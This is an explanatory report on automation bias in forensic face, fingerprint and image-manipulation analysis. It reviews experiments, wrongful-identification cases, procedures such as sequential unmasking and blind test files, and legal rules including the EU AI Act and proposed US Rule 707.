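Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 adults in the United States to act as face examiners, with no training required. The participants compared a surveillance picture of an armed robber with three candidates that a face-recognition program had supposedly found. The candidates were actually lookalikes from the internet, and the researchers randomly assigned them scores of 98, 90 and 84.

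| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought a face looked more like the robber when it had a higher score, even though the scores were meaningless. But the scores had no detectable effect on the final identifications. Of the 149 participants, 110 picked one of the three candidates, and they chose each about equally often. The percentage choosing each candidate has a margin of error of about nine points, so a modest effect remains possible. The results support an effect of automation bias only on perceived similarity, although Stewart and Kukucka write that it impeded attempts to identify the robber.

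All the candidates were presumably innocent, so the 110 people who picked one each made a false identification. It's not clear whether the scores contributed to these errors, because nobody saw the faces without scores.

Biographical information had a different effect in a second task, in which the same participants saw another robber and three other candidates. The display described one candidate, chosen at random, as having a record of similar crimes, another as having been in prison when the robbery took place, and the third as having served in the military. Of the 84 people who chose a candidate, 51.2% chose the man with the criminal record, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the veteran. Participants also rated the man with the record as looking more like the robber than the veteran did, but the overall difference in similarity ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

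The criminal record changed whom people identified, while the scores changed only how similar the faces looked. This contrast is less certain because the two tasks also used faces of different races, White in the first and Black in the second. Most participants were White, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race, so the second task may have been easier to bias. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 made fewer than two mistakes when they later judged six statements about what they had seen.

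The two influences also call for different treatment. An examiner has no use for a criminal record, because it is no evidence that two faces match. A genuine similarity score is evidence, but it can be counted twice. Suppose a system's score has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a match, and an examiner who hasn't seen the score reaches a judgement with a ratio of 10. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 200, or 23 decibans. But if the examiner did see the score, and the faces looked alike only because of it, the judgement adds nothing and the combined ratio is 20, or 13 decibans. A court that heard both the score and the judgement might still treat them as independent. The same error occurs with two modules that respond to one trace, but it is harder to correct here because examiners can't easily tell how much of their impression came from the score.

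A plain verdict can also shift perception. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated the similarity of faces after seeing an earlier decision about each pair. According to *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), the decisions came from a fictitious algorithm that was right half the time, and people's ratings moved towards its decisions whether those decisions were right or wrong.

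### Rank order directs attention

The best evidence from working examiners concerns the order of candidates in a list. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) studied 23 fingerprint examiners who used an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS). The researchers put altered search results into the examiners' normal casework. The study covered 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, or 55,200 comparisons. When a list included the true match, the researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

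The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications at the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down. Stewart and Kukucka, who describe the version of this study that Dror, Wertheim and two colleagues published in 2012, add that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first.

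The similarity scores of the matching prints, however, did not affect the examiners, just as random scores left identifications unchanged in the experiment on faces. This may be because an examiner can ignore a number but has to start somewhere on a list. The order then influences which print the examiner studies most carefully, even if the examiner doesn't trust the ranking.

In ordinary casework, it makes sense to start at the top of the candidate list, because most true matches appear there. But an examiner may then see agreement between the ridges because a print is ranked high, or stop looking after finding a plausible candidate. Casework mostly hides this habit because it usually leads to the right print, but an experiment can expose it by varying the true match's position in the list.

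A module-level explanation is also a ranked list if the display sorts modules by weight. For the van photograph, the compression-history check would be third, even though confirming its result would stop the accusation. Analysts might neglect the lower rows, as fingerprint examiners neglected the lower candidates, but the fingerprint study did not test such displays.

### Scores and verdicts

A system can show its score or only the resulting verdict. If the threshold for a match is 0.5, scores of 0.52 and 0.97 both become "match", although the first was nearly a mismatch.

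Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared the two displays in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*. Their participants were members of the public in London, of whom 54 saw scores and 56 saw verdicts. Each person judged 160 pairs of faces, first alone and then with the output of a real system that was right on every pair. Only 16 pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare in identity checks.

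The two groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but they used the output differently. People who saw scores became much more confident when the score was far from the threshold and changed their confidence less when it was close. For matching pairs, the correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68. For people who saw only verdicts, it was −0.11, not significantly different from zero, so their confidence changed as much on a borderline pair as on an obvious one.

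The group that saw the system's verdicts also needed less evidence to say "match", so they were more likely to miss an impostor. This difference appeared even in judgements people made before seeing the system's answer for a pair, and it emerged within the first 40 pairs. Mueller and colleagues think people learned to expect a match from a run of "match" verdicts.

Their third experiment complicates that account. It tested 111 people who saw no system output, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the group with verdicts. The group with scores stood out as more cautious. The scores may therefore have protected people from the effect of seeing so many matching pairs, and the verdicts themselves may have done little harm. The researchers recruited a separate group for each experiment, one after another, so chance differences between the groups could also have contributed.

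Scores help only if they are informative about the system's errors. In the doctoral thesis *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) showed people numerical scores beside wrong verdicts. The scores did not help them trust those verdicts less or change their decisions. A score of 0.86 on the van photograph could similarly be a useful sign of remaining doubt, or it could just make a wrong verdict look more precise.

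### Explanations used in place of the evidence

In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people opened less of the evidence when they had a written explanation. The researchers chose at random who received explanations, so it's fairly safe to conclude that the explanations caused the difference.

It is less clear that this did any harm. People without an explanation used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for people given reasons for the verdict and 32.1% for people given reasons for the system's uncertainty, but these differences were not statistically significant. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw an explanation instead of the source caught fewer wrong answers. One difference is that everyone in the fact-checking experiment could open the evidence with a click, and all but three of the 208 participants did so at least once.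 An explanation may do more harm when people have no evidence to check it against.

Warren and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the system. Those with more trust used the explanations more often (correlation 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). Both relationships are weak, accounting for 7% and 8% of the variation between people, and trust could be either the cause or the effect. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone else might have opened the evidence first, found a mistake and lost trust as a result.

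The paper also links trust to following the system's advice, but at least one set of its figures is probably wrong. The reported correlation was 0.43 across all participants, so people with more trust followed the advice more, but it was negative within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining the groups should not reverse the direction, because they did not differ detectably in trust or in how often they followed the advice.

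Explanations sometimes helped people find faults. One participant reported, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". This worked when the explanation made a claim that the reader could check against the evidence. It's harder to notice what an explanation leaves out, such as a module's contradicting result or, in the hotel study, useful differences outside the highlighted areas.

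The form of an explanation can also make it seem more credible. In the fact-checking experiment, which left out the names of the sources, some participants judged the evidence more credible if it contained statistics. Analysts could similarly trust the entry "+13 decibans" before asking how the laboratory measured it. Agreement between modules is also persuasive, even when it adds no information.

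### People also overrule correct outputs

Over-trust is only half of the problem. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which members of the public in the UK decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 84 pairs alone. Some then judged another 84 with the verdicts of a simulated system. The researchers based it on a real system that had solved every pair, and added errors on purpose. These are the results of the first four experiments:

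| System | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% accurate, verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% accurate, verdict and score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% accurate, people told the accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% accurate, people not told | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% accurate, people told the accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% accurate, people not told | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The accurate systems helped people a good deal, but people with help always did worse than the same system alone, mostly because they rejected good advice. In the first row, people with help got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The system got only two wrong, so at least 12 of the people's errors came from overruling a correct verdict.

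Participants overruled the system even though they knew it was right 97.6% of the time. An average participant had little reason to do so. Working alone, they would get about 21 of 84 pairs wrong, while the system would get two wrong. When the two disagreed, the system would therefore be right at least 19 times and the participant at most twice.

The same people also accepted some of its errors. When the system wrongly judged two different people to be the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell 15 points from when people had judged them alone, compared with three points in the group without help. This comparison used only two pairs of faces. The fifth experiment gave better evidence. Carragher and Hancock had one system make its errors on the pairs people found easiest, which more than 89% had judged correctly without help. Participants still often failed to correct the system.

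People therefore had a poor sense of when the system was wrong. Telling them to raise or lower their trust in it would lead them to accept more of its errors or reject more of its correct answers, respectively.

The system with 54.8% accuracy did not reduce people's accuracy, and Carragher and Hancock suggest that people could tell to some extent that it was unreliable. But people could also have followed the system regularly without their average accuracy changing, because its correct verdicts would have raised their accuracy on about half the pairs and its wrong ones would have lowered it on the other half.

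Mueller and colleagues found under-reliance even with a system that made no errors. They told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar faces, yet none got every pair right. Participants' answers to ten questions about their trust in AI were not significantly related to how much they improved with the system's help, but those who were better at matching faces on their own also made better use of the system.

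These results don't mean that forensic examiners should simply defer to their tools, because the face systems were nearly perfect on these particular photographs and few tools for detecting image manipulation come close to that accuracy. A human opinion is also most useful when it is independent. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which averaging the separate judgements of people and algorithms gave better results than either alone. An examiner who had already adopted the algorithm's answer could not contribute a separate judgement.

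### What researchers have tested on working examiners

Ng compared 28 professionals with 28 members of the public of similar age and gender. Of the professionals, 17 were facial examiners, who make detailed forensic comparisons. The others included facial reviewers, who make faster decisions in large numbers, and police investigators. For each of 40 pairs of faces, participants gave an answer, saw a verdict of "same" or "different" from what they believed was an AI system, and could then change their answer. Half the verdicts were wrong, and participants did not know how reliable the system was.

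| | Accuracy with correct verdicts | Accuracy with wrong verdicts | Trust in correct verdicts (0 to 100) | Trust in wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% | 55 | 35 |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% | 72 | 52 |

The professionals reported less trust in the system than the novices did, yet their accuracy was 23.6 points lower when its verdict was wrong than when it was correct. For novices, the gap was 19.3 points. Professionals were significantly more accurate than novices when the verdict was correct, but not when it was wrong. Wrong verdicts may therefore have removed much of the advantage of expertise, although a group of 28 is too small to measure how much remained.

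These gaps combine the help from correct verdicts with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. A more direct measure is how often people changed to a wrong answer. Professionals did so on 8.8% of pairs that showed different people and 14.8% of pairs that showed the same person. The rates for novices were only slightly higher, at 9.4% and 15.5%. Professionals are clearly susceptible too, but the test was unlike casework. A forensic examiner can normally spend much longer on a comparison and record each feature, and few laboratories would use a system that was wrong half the time.

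Other research also finds bias among professionals, but it mostly concerns information from outside the system. Stewart and Kukucka cite an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study they cite, misleading information affected experienced crime-scene investigators as much as students. They also note evidence that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which would protect against some false identifications.

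Professionals find it hard to choose the right face from a list of candidates, even without misleading information. Carragher and Hancock describe a test by White, Dunn and colleagues in which people searched for a face among the eight most similar candidates from a commercial system. Students made errors in more than half of the searches, and so did passport officers who used such software at work. The test measured how hard the task is, not how much people trusted the software.

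Many people who run face searches are not trained examiners. Stewart and Kukucka report that untrained users at seven US government agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. The experiments with members of the public may be a better guide to how these users behave than a study of specialists.

None of these studies gave working face or fingerprint examiners an explanation of why the system proposed a match, or a combined score broken down by module. There is evidence that rank order and plain verdicts influence such examiners, but the evidence that people use explanations in place of their own inspection comes from members of the public.

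### Wrongful identifications after a computer search

The three real cases below show how one person's trust in a candidate can spread to the people whose checks should have caught the mistake. Public accounts of these cases mention no explanation of the match, so the people involved were trusting the candidate itself, not a system's reasons for it.

In 2004 the FBI attributed a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. A search of the FBI's database had listed him fourth among 20 candidates. *More than zero* (2012) recounts that Kenneth Moses, a well-known independent examiner, called the comparison "quite difficult" but agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The FBI withdrew the identification and apologised a few weeks later, after the Spanish police had attributed the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian living in Spain.

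The human comparison failed, and the independent review repeated the error. Mayfield was not at the top of the candidate list, so rank order alone doesn't explain the mistake. The size of the database also matters. If one print in a million resembles a trace closely enough to fool an examiner, a search of ten million prints should find about ten. The search picks out those prints, so close similarity is less striking in a candidate from a search than in a suspect found by other means.

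In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face-recognition search on a poor surveillance picture had returned his old driving-licence photograph. The report described the result as an investigative lead, not a positive identification. A detective then showed a line-up that included the photograph to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had seen the thief only in the surveillance video.

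The search produced the wrong candidate, but the line-up turned that lead into an arrest. The line-up appeared to confirm the match independently but did not, because the algorithm had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and the contractor then judged that resemblance using the same video. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the city later settled a lawsuit that Williams brought.

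Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023 when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. A face-recognition search had matched a woman in petrol-station footage to a 2015 police photograph of Woodruff, and the victim then picked that photograph from a line-up. Unlike the contractor, he had met the people involved, but the search had already selected someone who looked like the woman in the footage, so his choice was weaker confirmation than it appeared. Police could have asked whether the woman in the footage was visibly pregnant, a check that did not depend on facial resemblance. Prosecutors dropped the charges about a month later.

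## Which working procedures and legal rules limit over-trust?

In both Detroit cases, a computer search chose a face and a person then confirmed it. Most procedures for limiting over-trust reverse that order or hide part of the system's output until people have judged the evidence themselves.

### Judging before seeing the output

The simplest procedure is for analysts to record their conclusion and reasons before opening the system's result. The score then cannot influence their first reading of the evidence, and their judgement stays separate from it, so a court can reasonably count both.

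*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which lay participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially when they saw it before making their own judgement.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's also affects professionals' judgement, but not always for the better. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording the answer did not slow them down, so the main drawback was under-reliance. An office that adopts this procedure should probably require a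 second opinion after a disagreement, because an analyst who has written down a conclusion may want to defend it.

If experts record their judgement before they see the system's verdict, a reviewer can see whether they later changed it and ask what new evidence justified the change. Recording a judgement doesn't stop people from abandoning it, though. The professionals in Ng's experiment all answered before they saw the system's verdict, and they still sometimes changed to a wrong answer.

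### Making advice slower to reach

Cognitive forcing means designing a display so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design showed the AI's advice only on request, another showed it after participants made a first decision, and the third made them wait for it.

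These versions reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explained advice, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the procedure may be less effective for the staff who most need help.

Newer experiments on cognitive forcing are less encouraging. In the eyewitness study by Kelso and colleagues, the version designed to make people think removed less bias than a bare estimate did. Kornowicz found no benefit from making people open the evidence themselves, and many didn't always open it. An office that tries cognitive forcing should therefore delay the combined score and keep the evidence visible.

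### Controlling what people know, and when

Linear sequential unmasking sets the order in which an examiner receives information. As Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) describe it, the examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and documents its features before seeing the suspect's print or profile. The examiner may later change the first analysis, but only within limits and with a written record. This is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner finds a feature in a smudged print because they have already seen it in the suspect's print.

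Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the method to work that involves no comparison with a suspect, in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*. They rank each piece of information by how relevant and objective it is and how strongly it could bias the examiner. For the van photograph, the claimed phone model is relevant and fairly objective, so the analyst should have it early. The analyst does not need to know that the party disputing the photograph has a record of fraud.

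The evidence for sequential unmasking is mostly indirect. Fingerprint examiners have changed earlier judgements after hearing about a confession or an alibi. This is a good reason to withhold such information, but it doesn't show how many errors the procedure prevents in casework. The procedure also needs somebody other than the analyst to decide what to release, which is difficult in a two-person office.

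Hiding scores and shuffling candidate lists address two separate ways a database search can influence examiners. The case for shuffling is stronger, because in the study by Dror and Wertheim, a print's position in the list affected working examiners but its score did not.

Shuffling costs time. Suppose a search puts the true match first in 90% of lists of 15 candidates, and otherwise anywhere below with equal probability. An examiner who works down the ranked list reaches the match after an average of

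0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8.5 = 1.75 comparisons

In a shuffled list, it takes an average of eight comparisons to reach the match. Shuffling only the top five would be a compromise, with an average of three comparisons when the match is among them. In a breakdown by module, listing the modules in a fixed order instead of by weight would take no extra work, and a contradicting result wouldn't always be near the bottom.

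Delaying a score is usually better than hiding it permanently, because hiding it permanently discards useful evidence. Participants in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues made good use of scores on borderline pairs.

### Second examiners and test files

A second examination is meant to catch errors that the first examiner cannot see. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) had 169 fingerprint examiners each judge about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners wrongly identified 0.1% of the non-matching pairs as matches and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs. Comparing different examiners' answers on the same pairs would have exposed all of the false identifications and most of the false exclusions.

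Those examiners worked without knowing one another's answers. If their errors had also been statistically independent, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded a matching pair only about 0.6% of the time (0.075 × 0.075). But examiners tend to make mistakes on the same difficult prints, so the real figure must be higher. A reviewer who knows the first conclusion adds even less protection, as the independent review in the Mayfield case suggests. A proper second examination roughly doubles the work, so an office might reserve it for disputed files and reports that accuse somebody.

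Test files with known answers target complacency, and they are the only procedure in this section that measures over-reliance in an office's own work. Such tests are practical, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020) show in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. Between 2015 and 2018, the Houston Forensic Science Center added 973 test samples to ordinary casework, in a programme that included digital and audio-video work. Its analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

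To measure over-reliance, a test file must be one on which the system is wrong. An office needs a fair number of these. If an analyst rejects the wrong output on all 30 such files, the true rate of over-reliance could still be as high as 9.5%, because

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

Bringing that upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 files without a mistake. A small office could pool its results across analysts and years, but this would hide one careless analyst among several careful ones. Somebody must also make the files, keep them out of real reports and replace them when analysts start to recognise them.

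### A protocol for the van photograph

The procedures form a sequence, with a log at each step. Boato and colleagues recommend recording which models and versions analysed a file, with what settings, in what order, and which analyst or system component did each part. This record is meant to let someone else reproduce the whole analysis.

| Step | What the analyst does | What goes into the log |
|---|---|---|
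| Receipt | Gets the file, the disputed region and the claimed phone model from a colleague, who holds back the rest of the case | The file's digital fingerprint (hash), its source, and what information the colleague released and when |
| First look | Examines the picture at full size before running any module | A dated judgement, with reasons and a rough probability |
| Scope | Compares each module's description with the file | Modules left out, and why |
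| Module results | Runs the modules and reads their separate results, with the combined score hidden | Versions, settings, running order, raw scores and maps |
| Interim judgement | Updates the first judgement and names the check to make first | The new judgement and what changed it |
| Combined score | Opens the score and the breakdown | The score, the time of opening, and an exact copy of the explanation shown |
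| Checks | Tests the results that could change the decision | Every check made, including those that found nothing |
| Second examination | Gives a colleague the evidence without the score or the conclusion | The colleague's own conclusion, written before any discussion |
| Report | Signs a conclusion | Reasons for following or departing from the output, and any disagreement that remains |

Keeping an exact copy of the explanation matters most when a language model generated it, because rerunning the model may produce different reasons.

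Suppose the analyst first sees nothing wrong with the van's edges or shadow and writes down 50%. The four modules then give the same results as before, and the combined score starts at 94.1%. The noise detector's result is the most valuable one to check, so the analyst obtains the original file and 20 unedited photographs from the same phone.

In 12 of those 20 photographs, the grain on a foreground object differs from the grain in the background about as much as it does on the van. The laboratory's likelihood ratio of 20 came from a test where 60% of manipulated photographs and 3% of authentic ones gave such a result. For this phone, it seems that 60% of authentic photographs give it. If 60% of manipulated photographs would still give it too, the ratio falls to 60/60 = 1, and the noise result is not evidence for or against manipulation.

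Twenty photographs give only a rough estimate. The true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 81%, which would put the ratio between about 1.5 and 0.7. Even a ratio of 1.5 is equivalent to less than 2 decibans, compared with the original 13.

The tampering map also marks foreground objects in most of the 20 photographs, so the analyst gives it a weight of zero too. That leaves only the two contradicting modules, and the probability of manipulation falls to 9.1%. The second examiner, who sees the original and the comparison photographs but not the score, also finds no good evidence of editing.

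The signed report gives that conclusion and discloses that the system returned 94.1%. The entry explaining the departure from the system's output could be a single sentence saying that the phone produces the same grain pattern in unedited photographs, as 12 of 20 comparison pictures show. Writing only "I disagreed with the system" would not be enough, because nobody could test it.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, mostly on other tasks, so an office should try the sequence on its own test files before relying on it. The full sequence would be too slow for routine screening but suits files that somebody will act on.

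### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that help law-enforcement authorities evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. A police laboratory's system for checking disputed photographs would probably qualify. The van photograph is part of a private lawsuit, so a system used by an expert hired by one side would probably fall outside that category.

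These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Law firm Cobalt's guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists law enforcement among the uses that this date covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for existing systems.

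Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, subject to exceptions in other laws. Neither article explicitly requires a breakdown by module or a test of whether the stated reasons are faithful.

Article 14 also does not specify how to demonstrate that oversight works, and an analyst who knows all about automation bias can still be affected by it. The article is more concrete on remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in street footage, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement if it would be disproportionate. The article also does not require the second person to work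 without knowing the first one's answer.

The Act requires users to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Court cases often last much longer, so a laboratory should save the logs with the case file.

### Proposed US Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they used. The requirements are less clear when there is no expert, for example when a police officer who doesn't know how a program works testifies that it gave the van photograph 0.86. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to the output itself in such cases.

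The proposed rule, FRE 707, is not in force and has stalled. The judiciary's advisory committee published a draft on "machine-generated" evidence for comment in August 2025, but on 7 May 2026 it decided not to proceed for now. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, reported the decision to the committee above it in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He describes mixed comments, with most commentators finding "machine-generated" too broad and some seeing no problem yet that needed a rule. In June the higher committee sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward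 mothballing" the project.

The revised draft that Furman reports is still the best guide to what the committee is considering. It covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain the process, courts should in most cases find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert could avoid that finding by describing how the system was trained and presenting validation studies with a low error rate.

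Under that exception, explanation is one way to show reliability, which seems right because fluent explanations are often unfaithful. The draft doesn't specify how low the error rate must be. The note includes questions about whether the validation conditions resembled the case, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. A laboratory that followed the van protocol could answer most of these questions. The note also includes a suggestion to warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, but the draft has no requirement about how the analyst and the system should work together.

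Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents Jeffrey Bellin's alternative proposal, which is to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman's committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

A separate working draft, Rule 901(c), is more relevant to the dispute over the van. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft would not apply if somebody had pasted in the van with ordinary editing software, although the committee has asked for advice on the draft's scope.

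In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the committee's legal adviser has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including odd or missing metadata, unexplained compression artefacts and the absence of the original file. Module results could therefore help open an inquiry, although missing metadata would be weak support on its own. Such disputes appear to be uncommon so far. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 reported a challenge to a recording or photograph as a deepfake.

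### The forensic regulator's code in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice has had statutory force since October 2023 and covers specified forensic activities in criminal investigations and proceedings. It requires laboratories to validate their methods before using them in casework, and experts to declare whether their work complies. A court may take a failure to comply into account, but this does not automatically exclude the evidence.

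The Code's approach of testing a method together with the people using it suits a combined system better than testing the software alone. The Regulator's guidance on cognitive bias recommends examining a trace before seeing the suspect's sample, and having a second person check the work without knowing the first result. Court rules require an expert's report to state who carried out each test and what information the expert relied on.

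These duties would require an expert to disclose that a forensic system contributed to an opinion. They don't settle how much detail the expert must give when breaking down a combined score, or whether a language model's account of its own verdict counts as a reason. The Code also doesn't cover every use. The lawsuit over the van, for example, is a civil case, and an office doing criminal work would need to check whether its kind of image analysis is among the specified activities.

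### Is a human in the loop enough?

All three sets of rules rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people generally cannot do this. He surveyed 41 human oversight policies and concluded that they make faulty systems look legitimate. The face-matching experiments support part of his argument, since people accepted some of the system's errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

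Osborne makes a related argument from within forensic science in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*. A scientist may approve an output without understanding it, and people learn to stop looking closely when a tool is usually right. Over time they may lose the skill that made their review useful. No single case would reveal this, because each approval would look reasonable.

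Most of these failures arguably come from badly organised review. Osborne wants reviewers to have the ability, authority, time, training and information to challenge a tool. An office can provide these conditions, for example by giving analysts comparison photographs and time to use them, and by protecting analysts who overrule a popular system. Green would go further and require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the system.

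In *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, Krishnan and Hofmann (2021) propose matching a model's steps to those a firearms examiner follows. They argue that an explanation does not ensure an accurate conclusion if the examiner can't see how its parts lead to the result. A fired bullet often has six scratched strips, called lands. An examiner aligns one pair of lands under a microscope, then turns both bullets together to check the other five pairs. Software that compared every land on one bullet with every land on the other would produce 36 results. If the bullets match, only six of those results, in a particular sequence, should show agreement. An examiner who saw the results in that sequence could check each one under the microscope.

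The van protocol follows the same principle, because each module result leads to something the analyst can inspect. Such a procedure can make a review more independent and leave a record that others can challenge, but it cannot make up for lost evidence. If the only surviving copy of the photograph had passed through three messaging apps, the analyst could follow every step and still have no good way to tell whether the van was there.
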